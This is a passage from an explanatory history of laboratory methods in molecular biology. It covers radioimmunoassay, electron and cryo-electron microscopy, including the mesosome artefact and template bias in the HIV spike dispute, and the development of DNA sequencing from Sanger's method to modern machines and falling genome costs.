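where S is the number of places, L the number of labelled molecules and U the number of unlabelled ones. With 50 places and 100 labelled molecules, half the radioactivity is bound. If the sample adds 100 unlabelled molecules, the fraction falls to a quarter, and with 300 it falls to an eighth. Real antibodies bind less neatly, so laboratories run samples with known amounts of insulin and read the unknown off the resulting curve. They also have to separate bound from free insulin before counting.

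The label here serves a different purpose from Schoenheimer's. Insulin contains no iodine, so attaching some changes the molecule, and *Immunoassays* notes that Yalow and Berson used labelled beef insulin to measure human insulin. The two insulins only have to compete for the same antibody, not be chemically identical, and the calibration corrects for moderate differences in how well they bind.

*The Historical Development of Immunoendocrine Concepts of Psychiatric Disorders and Their Therapy* reports that radioimmunoassay could measure hormones at nanomolar and even picomolar concentrations. Laboratories extended it to other hormones, drugs, vitamins, viruses and substances from tumours. It was less good at telling similar molecules apart. *Analytical Methods for the Determination of Neuroactive Steroids* describes it as highly sensitive but not specific enough for steroids, many of which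 have nearly the same shape. Measuring the radioactivity more precisely cannot solve this problem, because the antibody itself does not distinguish well enough between similar steroids.

Yalow shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in medicine; Berson had died in 1972. Many laboratories have since replaced the radioactive label with an enzyme that produces a colour, for safety reasons explained in *Enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay for the quantitative/qualitative analysis of plant secondary metabolites*. They still use antibodies to pick out the molecule they want to measure.

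## Electron microscopy, from the first cell images to atomic structures

Thomas Anderson used an electron microscope to take the pictures of phages that led Hershey and Chase to use a blender. The instrument forms images with electrons instead of light and can show details hundreds of times finer than a light microscope can. Physicists and engineers invented it in the 1930s, but biologists needed about twenty more years to learn how to prepare cells for it. Their methods also created an artefact that microbiologists mistook for a bacterial organ for two decades. Since the 1980s researchers have avoided most of that preparation by freezing molecules in water and averaging thousands of images by computer. The averaging can also produce artefacts, including a recognisable picture from pure noise.

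### Short waves and fragile samples

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so the image of a point is a small disc. Ernst Abbe worked out in 1873 how close two points can be before their discs merge:

d = λ / (2 sin α)

Here λ is the wavelength and α is half the angle of the cone of rays that the lens collects. For visible light, with a wavelength of about 5,000 Å, the best value of d is roughly 2,500 Å. Curry notes that bacteria, at around 10,000 Å, are just large enough to resolve, but proteins and other large molecules, at 20 to 500 Å, are too small.

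Electrons also behave as waves, with a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by their momentum. After acceleration through 100,000 volts, the wavelength is 0.037 Å, over a hundred thousand times shorter than that of visible light. Magnetic coils can focus the beam, but they bend the outermost rays too strongly and blur the image, so designers let through only a narrow cone of rays. If the cone's half-angle α is about 0.01 radians, or half a degree, the smallest separation the microscope can resolve, d, is 0.037 / 0.02, or about 1.9 Å. This would be enough to separate many neighbouring atoms, but even in the 1950s microscopes reached only the 10 Å or so that Weaver reported.

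Biological samples cause more trouble than the lenses. Air scatters electrons, so the microscope needs a vacuum, which dries out wet samples. The beam also penetrates only about 1,000 Å of tissue, much less than the thickness of a bacterium. Contrast is poor because cells consist mainly of light atoms, which scatter electrons about as much as the surrounding water or plastic does. The beam also destroys the sample. *A Primer to Single-Particle Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (Cheng, Grigorieff and colleagues, 2015) describes how electrons deposit energy in the specimen, break its chemical bonds and eventually make it collapse. A stronger beam would give a clearer picture but do more damage.

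### RCA looks for biologists

Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll invented the electron microscope in Germany in 1931. According to Washington State University's *North America's first electron microscope* (2018), two physicists there read about it and began building a prototype in their spare time, without funding, using a discarded hospital X-ray machine for power. In 1939 German researchers, including Ruska's brother Helmut, a physician, published pictures showing tobacco mosaic virus as thin rods, the first time anyone had seen a virus of that size.

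The American radio manufacturer RCA sold its first electron microscope in December 1940, according to Smith (1941), who managed its design section for the instrument. Few of its customers at first were in biology. In *Picture Control*, a history of the electron microscope in American biology from 1940 to 1960, Rasmussen asks how scientists take up new devices and how the devices then change what they know. RCA encouraged biologists to take up the microscope by paying for a research fellowship under a National Research Council committee set up to find biological uses for it. The fellow, a physical chemist named Anderson, worked at RCA's laboratories in New Jersey with biologists who brought their own specimens. He photographed tobacco mosaic virus with Wendell Stanley and phages with Salvador Luria.

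Viruses were easier to image than cells because they are thin enough for the beam and many keep their shape when dry. Cells are too thick, so in 1945 Keith Porter, Albert Claude and Ernest Fullam grew chick cells that spread out flat, fixed them with osmium tetroxide and photographed the thin edges. They could see mitochondria, which release energy from food, and a lace-like network that nobody had described before.

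To look inside thicker cells, biologists had to slice them. They fixed the cell with osmium tetroxide, which reacts with membranes and holds them in place. Then they replaced the water with alcohol and the alcohol with a liquid plastic, let the plastic harden, and cut it with a glass or diamond knife into sections a few hundred ångströms thick. Stains containing lead or uranium, along with the osmium, supplied the missing contrast. The picture therefore shows mainly where heavy metal has collected, and a biologist has to infer from it what the living cell looked like.

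A summary of Rasmussen's research, posted on the grant database Grantome, describes the early preparation methods as "quite inadequate". During the 1940s and 1950s, biologists adapted some methods from light microscopy, borrowed others from unrelated fields and invented the rest. Each major change in method made cells look different in surprising ways, so microscopists also had to work out how to tell real structures from damage. They could examine only tiny amounts of material. In a 1948 speech quoted in Invention & Technology's *Making The Invisible Visible*, James Hillier, the physicist most responsible for RCA's microscope, estimated that a quick look at the structures in one square inch would take 40 years. Even so, SRI's *Transmission electron microscope* reports that more than 2,000 electron microscopes were in use a generation after RCA's first.

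### The mesosome

Hillier and George Chapman published some of the first very thin sections of bacteria in 1953. In the following years, microscopists often saw a bag of folded membrane attached to the inside of the cell membrane. By about 1960 microbiologists called it the mesosome, and most took it for an organelle comparable to a mitochondrion. They suggested that it helped build the wall between dividing cells, separate copies of the DNA, or release energy from food. A 1975 review, cited by the philosopher Sylvia Culp in *Defending Robustness* (1994), spent nearly 60 pages on mesosomes.

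Biologists believed in the mesosome, a supposed structure in bacteria, from about 1960 to 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012). Bacteria are too small for a light microscope to show such a structure, so all the evidence came from electron micrographs. Microscopists prepared the cells in two ways. They fixed some, usually with osmium tetroxide, and sectioned them in plastic. They froze others quickly and cracked the ice, which tends to split along membranes. Freezing also involved chemicals, because ice crystals would have torn the cells apart without an antifreeze such as glycol. At first, mesosomes appeared under a variety of conditions.

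In the 1970s, results began to conflict. The membranes of several bacteria looked different when M. T. Silva changed how he used osmium tetroxide. Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore found far fewer mesosomes in unfixed cells than in fixed ones. Other experiments showed that the fixatives directly damaged membranes. In 1983, Jacques Dubochet and colleagues saw no mesosomes in bacteria they had frozen without fixative, stain or antifreeze. By the mid-1980s, microbiologists had concluded that preparing the bacteria for microscopy created the mesosomes.

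Historians and philosophers disagree about the reasoning that led to this conclusion, specifically about robustness, the idea that a result deserves belief when several independent methods agree on it. Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness failed when tested on the mesosome. For 15 years, microscopists using a variety of techniques had taken their pictures as support for something that turned out not to exist. In his view, they had no reliable rule for choosing between conflicting observations. They judged a preparation by whether it gave the right picture, and the picture by whether the preparation was good. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

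Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research papers supports robustness. On her account, microbiologists accepted mesosomes while a varied body of evidence favoured them, and dropped them when the evidence against them became even more varied. But nobody has a way to measure how robust a body of evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection, drawing on Jacob Stegenga's point that evidence from several methods often conflicts. If some methods show mesosomes and others do not, a rule of trusting agreement cannot settle whether mesosomes exist.

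Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected robustness altogether. He argued that if microbiologists had used it, they would never have believed in mesosomes. In his view they relied instead on "reliable process reasoning", trusting a picture to the extent that they had reason to think the process behind it was faithful. They trusted fixation until experiments showed that it damaged membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber thinks even this makes the case sound too special. He sees an ordinary causal experiment, in which the fixative caused the mesosome. Rasmussen answered his critics in 2001 by arguing that the microbiologists' methods had kept changing, as methods do in all experimental work. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, went back to the research papers to contest this.

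Hudson and Weber seem closest to explaining why microbiologists stopped believing in mesosomes. Agreement between sections and frozen cells was weaker evidence than it looked, because both preparations usually exposed living membranes to chemicals first. In the decisive experiments, microbiologists varied that step and observed how the mesosomes changed. But Culp is right that a second method mattered, because they needed a way to photograph unfixed cells before they could compare them with fixed ones.

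Weber's kind of experiment also explains why the same doubts did not lead biologists to reject the mitochondrion. Biologists could collect mitochondria from broken cells in a centrifuge and measure their chemical activity, so their evidence did not come from micrographs alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody ever managed to isolate a mesosome.

*The role of theory in the use of instruments* (Rasmussen and Chalmers, 2001) discusses how much a scientist must know about electrons to use an electron microscope. In this episode, knowing more about electrons would have made no difference, because the microscope recorded the membrane bags accurately. Researchers did not know what osmium tetroxide does to a bacterium.

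### Freezing molecules and averaging their images

Dubochet's work with bacteria was an early use of the rapid freezing on which cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, depends. Water normally forms crystals as it freezes, and these damage the specimen and hide it behind dark bands. If a very thin film of water cools fast enough, it becomes a glass before its molecules can line up into crystals. Researchers put a drop of protein solution on a metal grid with a perforated carbon film, blot away nearly all the liquid and plunge the grid into liquid ethane. Liquid nitrogen then keeps the grid cold in the microscope. The protein stays surrounded by water even in the microscope's vacuum, and it needs no fixative or stain.

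Without stain, contrast is very low, and only a weak beam is safe. Cheng and colleagues give a typical limit of about 20 electrons per square ångström for a single exposure. Electrons arrive at random, so if a patch of one square ångström receives 20 on average, the count will typically vary by √20, or about 4.5 electrons. Suppose that protein in the beam changes the expected count by 2 per cent, or 0.4 electrons. The signal is then 0.09 times the noise, and no lens can improve this ratio.

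Averaging can. If N images show the same molecule in the same position, adding them multiplies the signal by N, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only as √N. So

signal-to-noise of the average = √N × signal-to-noise of one image

To raise the ratio from 0.09 to 3, a researcher needs about 1,100 images of that view.

Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin first did this with a crystal, in which the molecules are already lined up. They studied bacteriorhodopsin, a protein that forms flat crystals one molecule thick in the membrane of a salt-loving microbe. Electron micrographs of such crystals preserve the phases, which are lost on the film used in X-ray crystallography. In his Nobel lecture, Henderson (2017) recalls being impressed by Unwin's talk on improving contrast with a gold-coated thread of spider silk. In 1975, after eighteen months of collaboration, they produced a three-dimensional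 map at 7 Å that showed the protein's helices as rods.

Most proteins do not form such crystals. Joachim Frank and others developed ways to average images of single particles, which are individual molecules lying in the ice at random angles. Each image is a projection, which adds up all the material along the beam, as a medical X-ray does. The reconstruction relies on a theorem that the Fourier transform of a two-dimensional projection is a flat slice through the centre of the three-dimensional object's transform, at right angles to the beam. Molecules at different angles supply different slices. With enough slices, a computer can fill in the whole transform and invert it to get a three-dimensional map of the molecule.

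The computer first has to find each molecule's orientation and position, which takes three angles and two sideways shifts per image. The usual procedure starts with a rough model. The computer calculates how the model would look from thousands of directions, gives each real image the direction that matches best, builds a new map and repeats. The first model can come from pairs of pictures of a specimen tilted by a known angle. It can also come from the images themselves, because any two slices through the centre of the transform must share a line.

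An unstained molecule is almost invisible in focus, so microscopists deliberately take images out of focus. This brings out the overall shape but reverses the contrast of some finer details and removes others. They correct for this by calculating the effect from the theory of the lens and by taking images at several focus settings, so that details missing from one image appear in another.

Theory suggested that a few thousand images could be enough for an atomic structure, but Grigorieff wrote in 2013 that large symmetrical complexes had required several hundred thousand to a few million molecules. Film and earlier electronic cameras were part of the problem because they added noise. The molecules also moved when the beam hit them. Direct electron detectors, which register electrons without first turning them into light, came onto the market around 2013. *Single particle electron cryomicroscopy*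 (Vinothkumar and Henderson, 2016) puts their efficiency at two to three times that of earlier detectors. The new detectors also read out so fast that an exposure becomes a short movie, and software can line up the frames to correct for the movement.

| Year | Specimen | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | bacteriorhodopsin, flat crystals | 7 Å |
| 1990 | bacteriorhodopsin, flat crystals | 3.5 Å |
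| 2008 | a virus with high symmetry | 3.9 Å |
| 2010 | a chaperonin, which helps proteins fold | 4.0 Å |
| 2013 | TRPV1, a heat-sensing channel in nerve cells | 3.4 Å |
| 2020 | apoferritin, an iron-storage protein | just above 1.2 Å |

Flat crystals and high symmetry had made the earlier cases easier. TRPV1 has only fourfold symmetry, and nobody had been able to crystallise it whole. Cheng and colleagues credit the detectors and the films for this advance, since several existing software packages reached near-atomic resolution once the images improved. By 2022, according to *MeasureIce*, resolutions finer than 3 Å had become common. Dubochet, Frank and Henderson, who shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in chemistry for cryo-EM, had all studied physics.

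### Einstein from noise

Averaging images removes random errors only if the images are aligned correctly. When the images are almost all noise, a computer that aligns them to a model can reproduce that model in the average, whatever the images contain.

Maxim Shatsky and colleagues demonstrated this in 2009 with 1,000 images of white noise and a photograph of Albert Einstein. They shifted each noise image to where it best matched the photograph, then averaged the shifted images. The average was a blurry but recognisable portrait of Einstein, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints.

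A simpler case shows how this happens. The reference is a row of 100 pixels, all dark except for a bright one in the middle. The data are 1,000 rows of noise, in which every pixel is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plain average of these rows is close to 0 everywhere, with errors of about 0.03. But if each row is first shifted to best match the reference, with its end wrapping round to the start, its largest number always lands in the middle. The largest of 100 such numbers is typically about 2.5, so the average of the shifted rows has a peak of about 2.5 in the middle and is close to 0 elsewhere, which reproduces the reference's bright pixel from rows that contain only noise.

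Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out what happens with any reference. Call the reference x, the noise images n₁ to n_M, and the best shift for each image Rᵢ. The final picture is

x̂ = (1/M) Σ (nᵢ shifted back by Rᵢ)

A noise image matches the reference best when the ripples in their Fourier sums, especially the strong ones, have their crests in the same places. Choosing the best shift therefore biases the phases of the noise towards those of the reference. The bias is slight in any one image, but it is in the same direction in all of them, so it remains after averaging while the rest of the noise cancels.

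Balanov and colleagues proved that the phases of the average converge on those of the reference. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of images, so collecting more images makes the false portrait sharper. The result looks like Einstein because phases largely determine where edges and outlines fall, but it is not an exact copy because the strengths of the ripples need not converge. The proof of phase convergence assumes certain kinds of noise, but even with other kinds the average stays positively correlated with the reference.

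The same thing can go wrong before alignment, when researchers find the particles in each micrograph. Programs often do this by looking for patches that resemble a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) applied this procedure to micrographs that contained only noise and again obtained structures. Similarly, given many rows of 100 pixels of noise, averaging only the rows that happen to be bright in the middle would produce a bright middle, even without shifting any of them.

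### The HIV spike

In 2013 this became a dispute about a real protein, the spike that HIV uses to enter cells. The spike is made of three identical units and is also the main target for a vaccine. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) described it at about 11 Å as a cage with an empty space along its axis. Mao, Wang and colleagues then published a map at 6 Å in *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2013).

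Henderson, Sriram Subramaniam and Marin van Heel all questioned in print whether the map was valid. They doubted that the HIV images contained any particles. Henderson used the Einstein picture to show what could have gone wrong. NCCAT's *Validation* (2022), a lecture from an American cryo-EM centre, compares the HIV study with work on β-galactosidase, an enzyme whose particles are visible in the micrographs.

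The group deposited some of its original micrographs in a public archive that August and defended its method the next month. Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013), in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*, argued that a researcher can pick particles with a template and then check them with a different mathematical procedure that does not use the template. If the first step has found only noise, the second should fail to reproduce the template. They tested this with two negative controls, sets of micrographs known to contain no protein. The template picked 4,485 "particles" from 200 simulated micrographs of noise and 4,591 from 218 real micrographs of frozen buffer.

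When they ran the second procedure on the simulated noise, starting from a random noise image, more than 3,000 rounds of alignment produced nothing like the template. But the controls also showed that picking introduced a strong bias, because a plain average of the chosen noise patches reproduced the template without any alignment. The defence therefore depended entirely on the second procedure removing that bias. Even if it did so on pure noise, this would not show that the HIV micrographs contained protein.

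That October, three papers from two other groups described a different structure, with three helices around the axis where Mao's group had reported a cavity. Grant, in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, reported that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. One of the new maps came from cryo-EM at about 6 Å, according to an abstract on Proteopedia. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, researchers had solved the structure independently by cryo-EM and by X-ray crystallography, which has no particle-picking step.

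Mao's group used the uncut precursor of the spike, while the crystallographers used a soluble version that had been cut and stabilised by mutations, so the two could in principle differ in structure. But no independent method gave the cavity comparable support, and Cheng and colleagues later judged that template bias had "likely played a deciding role" in the HIV study.

### Checking one half of the data against the other

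The standard test of a cryo-EM map is to split the images into two halves, build a map from each and see how far they agree. NCCAT (2026) gives the usual size of a data set as 10,000 to a million particle images. The comparison, called Fourier shell correlation, takes the Fourier terms F₁ and F₂ of the two maps at one level of detail at a time:

FSC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which makes the product depend on the difference between the phases. Identical maps give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The value normally falls as the detail gets finer, and researchers report the resolution at which it crosses a threshold, commonly 0.143. At that threshold, if the noise in the two halves of the data is independent, a map made from all the data should correlate at 0.5 with the true structure.

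This condition is essential because if a computer aligned two separate sets of noise images to the same photograph of Einstein, both would produce Einstein and the two halves would agree very well. Researchers now refine each half separately from the beginning, a procedure known as the "gold standard". Some had recommended it by 2000, but it took years to catch on. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, noted that microscopists were reluctant to use the main safeguards because these gave less impressive resolutions.

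Chen and colleagues proposed a negative control for each data set. They replace all detail finer than a chosen limit with noise and run the entire reconstruction again. Any agreement between the halves beyond that limit must come from the procedure. If the real data give an FSC of 0.40 at some level of detail and the substituted data give 0.20, the corrected value is

(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

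Independent halves can still share a bias if the same template picked all the particles, and they can then agree on a structure that is not there. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the field has a real gold standard, and advise treating a reported resolution as a broad guideline. They recommend using templates only when particles are clearly visible in the micrographs, and repeating the analysis with different software. When researchers repeated the TRPV1 analysis with a second program, the maps looked very similar and agreed in their best parts, but some weaker features at the edges differed. Only about 60 per cent of the particles in one program's best class were also in the other's.

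Since 2022 the public archive for cryo-EM maps has required researchers to deposit both half-maps of a single-particle structure, so that others can repeat the comparison. The Protein Data Bank also publishes a validation report with each entry, such as wwPDB's *EM Validation Summary Report* (2024) for a stabilised HIV spike at 4.5 Å. Nobody can yet calculate how much bias a complete cryo-EM analysis introduces. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the theory from shifted images to rotations and projections, but picking, alignment, sorting and reconstruction all affect one another, and researchers still mostly analyse them one at a time.

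## DNA sequencing and how far it came from physics

Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its bases. By the 1960s biologists knew that this order specifies proteins, but they had no practical way to read it, and X-ray patterns from DNA fibres could not show it. In 1977 Frederick Sanger, a biochemist in Cambridge, introduced the method that most laboratories eventually adopted. It relies on an enzyme from a gut bacterium. Physics supplied ways to separate and detect molecules, and later lasers and cameras, but chemists and biologists worked out how to read the bases. Sequencing is therefore the hardest case for the claim that molecular biology kept the tools of physics.

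### Copies that stop at a known base

Sanger had already won a Nobel Prize for finding the order of the amino acids in insulin. He had cut the protein into pieces, identified them and deduced how they fitted together. DNA was harder because its molecules are much longer than proteins and are made of fewer and more similar kinds of unit, so the pieces are difficult to tell apart (Heather and Chain, 2016, *The sequence of sequencers*). With the cutting approach, Sanger's group could read only about 50 bases of DNA.

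He then tried copying DNA instead of cutting it, and a side effect of the radioactive labelling gave him the idea for a new method. Sanger (1980) recalled in *Determination of Nucleotide Sequences in DNA* that his group had to supply the labelled building block at a low concentration to make the copies highly radioactive. When that building block was A, many copies stopped just before where an A belonged, so the lengths of the unfinished copies showed where the A's were.

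*DNA sequencing with chain-terminating inhibitors* (Sanger, Nicklen and Coulson, 1977) described a more reliable way to stop the copies from growing. The enzyme DNA polymerase builds a new strand along a single strand of DNA, the template, by adding one matching nucleotide (a base with its sugar and phosphate) at a time. It can only extend an existing strand, so the experimenter first attaches a short one, the primer, to the template next to the region of interest. Dideoxynucleotides are nucleotides that lack the chemical group to which the next one attaches, so the chain cannot grow further once the enzyme adds one.

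The experimenter divides the mixture among four tubes. Each tube contains the ordinary nucleotides, one of which is radioactive, and the terminating form of a different base. In the T tube, the enzyme usually puts an ordinary T where a T belongs, but occasionally it adds the terminating form, which ends the chain. The tube ends up with chains of different lengths that all start at the primer and end at a T. The experimenter loads the four mixtures side by side on a thin slab of gel and applies a voltage. Short chains move through the gel faster than long ones, and photographic film shows where the radioactive chains are.

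Take a made-up example, in which the primer is 20 bases long and the enzyme adds A, C, G, T, T, A, G and C. The film would show these bands, with the shortest chains at the bottom:

| Chain length | A tube | C tube | G tube | T tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | | band | | |
| 27 | | | band | |
| 26 | band | | | |
| 25 | | | | band |
| 24 | | | | band |
| 23 | | | band | |
| 22 | | band | | |
| 21 | band | | | |

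Reading upwards gives ACGTTAGC. The template has the partner of each base, TGCAATCG.

The proportion of terminator has to be right. If the enzyme adds a terminator with probability p at each T, the fraction of chains that stop at the nth T is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When p is one half, fewer than one chain in a thousand gets past the tenth T, and the upper part of the gel is blank. When p is 1 per cent, nearly half the chains get past 75 T's, about the number in 300 bases. Sanger and his colleagues needed roughly a hundred times as much terminator as ordinary nucleotide, because the enzyme adds the ordinary kind much more readily.

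The gel produced its own artefacts. A chain can fold back and pair with itself, which changes how fast it moves through the gel, so several bands pile up in one place. In one experiment, four G's in a row appeared as a single strong band. Sanger and colleagues advised checking each result with another technique or on the opposite strand, where the pile-ups usually fall at different positions.

The first DNA that Sanger's group sequenced completely came from a phage called φX174 and has 5,386 bases. Some stretches of it belonged to two genes at once, which the cell reads from different starting points. Sequences from human mitochondria showed that the triplet TGA, normally a signal to stop, stands for an amino acid there, although biologists had believed that all living things use the same genetic code. No general theory of the gene had led the group to expect either result.

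### A physicist's chemical method

Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Sanger and Paul Berg, started as a theoretical physicist and wrote his doctorate on the scattering of elementary particles. Gilbert recalls in *Walter Gilbert* that in the summer of 1960 James Watson told him about an experiment to find messenger RNA, the short-lived RNA copy of a gene. Gilbert joined the experiment and, apart from a brief return to physics, stayed in biology.

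Walter Gilbert came to sequencing "by accident", according to his Nobel lecture, *DNA Sequencing and Gene Structure* (1980). He was studying a protein that switches off a bacterial gene by binding to the DNA beside it, and he and Allan Maxam had spent several years sequencing the 25 base pairs it covers. In 1975 a visitor, Andrei Mirzabekov, urged him to treat the DNA with dimethyl sulphate, which attacks G's and A's, to find out which of them the protein shielded. Gilbert realised that if only one end of the DNA carried a radioactive label, the length of each labelled fragment would show which base the chemical had attacked. The bands were so clear that he and Maxam could use the same procedure to read an unknown sequence.

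In the finished method, the experimenter labels one end of a piece of DNA with phosphorus-32 and divides the sample among four chemical treatments. *Impact of Nucleic Acid Sequencing on Viroid Biology* lists a standard set. Dimethyl sulphate attacks G, formic acid removes both A and G, hydrazine attacks both C and T, and hydrazine with a high concentration of salt attacks only C. Piperidine then breaks the chain wherever a base has been damaged. On the gel, a G gives a band in each of the first two lanes, and an A gives one only in the second. A C gives a band in both the third and fourth lanes, and a T gives one only in the third.

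Gilbert explains that the treatment has two steps because the first must be selective and the second must be complete. He stopped the first when it had damaged only about one base in each fragment. The second must be complete because leftover damage would blur the bands, and its chemistry can be harsh because the target is already marked. Maxam and Gilbert (1977), in *A new method for sequencing DNA*, expected to read at least 100 bases from the label. By 1980 the method could read 200 to 400.

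The new methods could also be used to check protein sequences. When a student of Gilbert's sequenced the gene for the switching protein, he found that chemists had missed two amino acids at one place and eleven at another. Protein fragments can have very different properties and be lost during purification, whereas DNA fragments behave much alike and differ mainly in length.

The American Institute of Physics news report *Nobel prize in chemistry to Berg, Gilbert and Sanger* gave the new speed as several hundred bases per person per day, but that was the rate for reading prepared samples. Another of Gilbert's students, who had never sequenced anything, took 13 months to sequence both strands of a 4,362-base DNA ring, an average of about 22 bases a day. The student spent most of that time preparing the fragments.

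### Which parts were physics

The ingredients of the two methods came from several fields:

| Ingredient | Purpose | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| DNA polymerase | copies the template | enzymology |
| Dideoxynucleotides | stop the copies | organic chemistry |
| Dimethyl sulphate, hydrazine | damage chosen bases | organic chemistry |
| Restriction enzymes | cut DNA at fixed sequences | microbiology |
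| Cloning in phages | supplies pure single strands | genetics |
| Phosphorus-32 | makes the chains visible on film | nuclear physics |
| Gel electrophoresis | sorts chains by length | physical chemistry and biochemistry |

AIP attributed both methods to gels' ability to separate chains that differ by a single base. Both methods needed this, but sorting chains by length is informative only if the experimenter knows which base each chain ends with, and that knowledge came from chemistry. Electrophoresis came only partly from physics. Arne Tiselius, a student of Svedberg's, made it a precise method for proteins in the 1930s, and biochemists later introduced the gels.

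Gilbert's training in physics adds little to the case that sequencing came from physics. It may have helped him think of the problem as one of measuring lengths, but his method used no particle theory, and it came from a question about how a protein recognises DNA.

Sequencing also makes it harder to separate the theory of the instrument from the theory of the subject. The theory of X-ray scattering applies to salt as well as to proteins, but understanding Sanger's method requires knowing how an enzyme copies DNA, which is itself a discovery about living things. So the claim that the decisive tools came from physics is wrong for sequencing. The other half of the claim holds up better, since Sanger and Gilbert did not learn how to read a base from any physicist's general account of life.

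### Lasers and the Department of Energy

Physics contributed more once engineers began to automate the work. In 1986 Leroy Hood's group at the California Institute of Technology replaced the radioactive label with four fluorescent dyes, one for each base. A laser near the end of the gel made each passing band glow, and a detector recorded its colour, so nobody had to develop a film or read it by eye. Once chemists attached the dyes to the terminators, all four reactions could run in one tube. Later machines replaced the slab of gel with thin capillaries, and laboratories could sequence hundreds of samples at once. Heather and Chain credit these machines with helping to finish the first draft of the human genome years ahead of schedule.

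The proposal to sequence that genome also owed something to the institutions of physics. The US Department of Energy had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research on radiation damage, including the question of whether the children of atomic bomb survivors carried new mutations. Charles DeLisi, who had trained as a physicist and ran the department's health research, saw that a complete reference sequence would help answer it. He promoted the idea in 1985 and 1986, before the National Institutes of Health took it up. Many biologists were suspicious, partly because the department also built nuclear weapons. But its laboratories had relevant skills and equipment. Los Alamos and Livermore had machines for sorting chromosomes with lasers, and the Los Alamos physicist Walter Goad had started the collection of sequences that became GenBank, the main American archive.

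The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health launched the Human Genome Project together in 1990. The department's sequencing centre took on chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, about a tenth of the genome. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the draft cost about $300 million worldwide, and the National Institutes of Health paid for 50 to 60 per cent of it. Physicists helped start the project, but biologists did most of the work and their funders paid for most of it.

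### How much random reading is enough

A read from one of these machines was slightly under 1,000 bases long, while the human genome has about 3 billion. Researchers therefore break many copies of the DNA at random points, read the pieces and use a computer to join those that overlap. Sanger's group had already done this with phages. In 1988, Eric Lander and Michael Waterman, both mathematicians by training, published the standard estimate of how many reads such a project needs.

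Let the genome have G bases, and suppose that N reads of length L fall on it at random. The coverage c is NL/G, the average number of times a base gets read. One read misses a given base with probability 1 − L/G, so the chance that every read misses it is

(1 − L/G)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᶜ

At fivefold coverage, a fraction of about e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, of the bases goes unread, which is about 20 million bases in a genome of 3 billion. These are scattered across many gaps. A read is the last one before a gap if no other read starts within its length. The probability of this is also about e⁻ᶜ, where c is the coverage, so N reads leave roughly Ne⁻ᶜ gaps. With reads of 500 bases, fivefold coverage takes 30 million reads and leaves about 200,000 gaps, or more if the computer needs a long overlap to join two reads.

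The formula also explains why Sanger's group found fewer new bases per read as it sequenced a larger phage. At first the group could collect 500 to 1,000 new bases a day, but when about 90 per cent of the DNA was done, most of each new read repeated what they already had. When c is 2.3, random reads leave a tenth of the bases unread, so a 200-base read adds 20 new bases on average. Sanger suggested switching to targeted methods for the last stretches.

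Real genomes do not quite meet the assumption of randomness. Some stretches are hard to copy, and others repeat almost identically, so a computer cannot determine where a read from them belongs. More short reads don't solve this. The Human Genome Project announced a finished sequence in 2003, but in 2022 an international consortium used machines that produce much longer reads to add nearly 200 million bases, largely in repetitive regions.

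### Millions of reads at once

In the mid-2000s, 454 Life Sciences introduced a new kind of machine that detected nucleotides as the polymerase added them to a growing DNA strand, instead of sorting chains by length. DNA fragments were attached to tiny beads, with one kind of fragment on each bead, and the beads were placed in about a million wells. The machine then washed one type of nucleotide at a time over them. When the polymerase added a nucleotide, a firefly enzyme turned the by-product into a flash of light, and a camera chip beneath the wells recorded it. Three A's in a row gave a flash three times as bright as one, but brightness became unreliable for counting runs longer than four or five.

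The more successful method came from Solexa, a company that two Cambridge chemists founded and Illumina later bought. The method attaches DNA fragments to glass and copies each one into a small cluster. Each nucleotide carries a dye and a chemical block that stops the strand from growing, as Sanger's terminators did, but this block can be removed. Every cluster therefore adds one base and stops. Lasers light up the dyes, a camera records the colour of each cluster, and a chemical step removes the dye and the block before the next round. The first machines read only 35 bases from each fragment, but read a very large number of fragments at once. Heather and Chain report that sequencing capacity doubled every five months between 2004 and 2010, compared with about two years for computer chips.

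One of the largest current machines, the UG200 from Ultima Genomics, replaces the glass with a spinning silicon wafer under two fixed cameras. The University of Minnesota's sequencing centre, UMGC, lists its output as up to 20 billion reads, or 6 trillion bases, in a run of less than a day. That is enough for 66 human genomes at 30-fold coverage. Sanger's group would have needed 16 million years to sequence that many bases at a thousand a day.

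Costs fell just as dramatically, although published figures cover different things. NHGRI counts labour, equipment and overheads as well as chemicals, but leaves out most of the later analysis (*Cost Categories*). DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* uses NHGRI data for its 2001 and 2022 figures. The prices Ultima Genomics announced (2025, 2026) are for sequencing supplies.

| Year | Cost per human genome | Basis |
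|---|---|---|
| 2001 | over $95 million | NHGRI estimate |
| 2006 | about $14 million | NHGRI estimate, draft quality |
| Mid-2015 | just over $4,000 | NHGRI estimate, draft quality |
| 2022 | $525 | NHGRI estimate |
| 2025 | $80 | Ultima Genomics, supplies |
| 2026 | $60 | Ultima Genomics, supplies |

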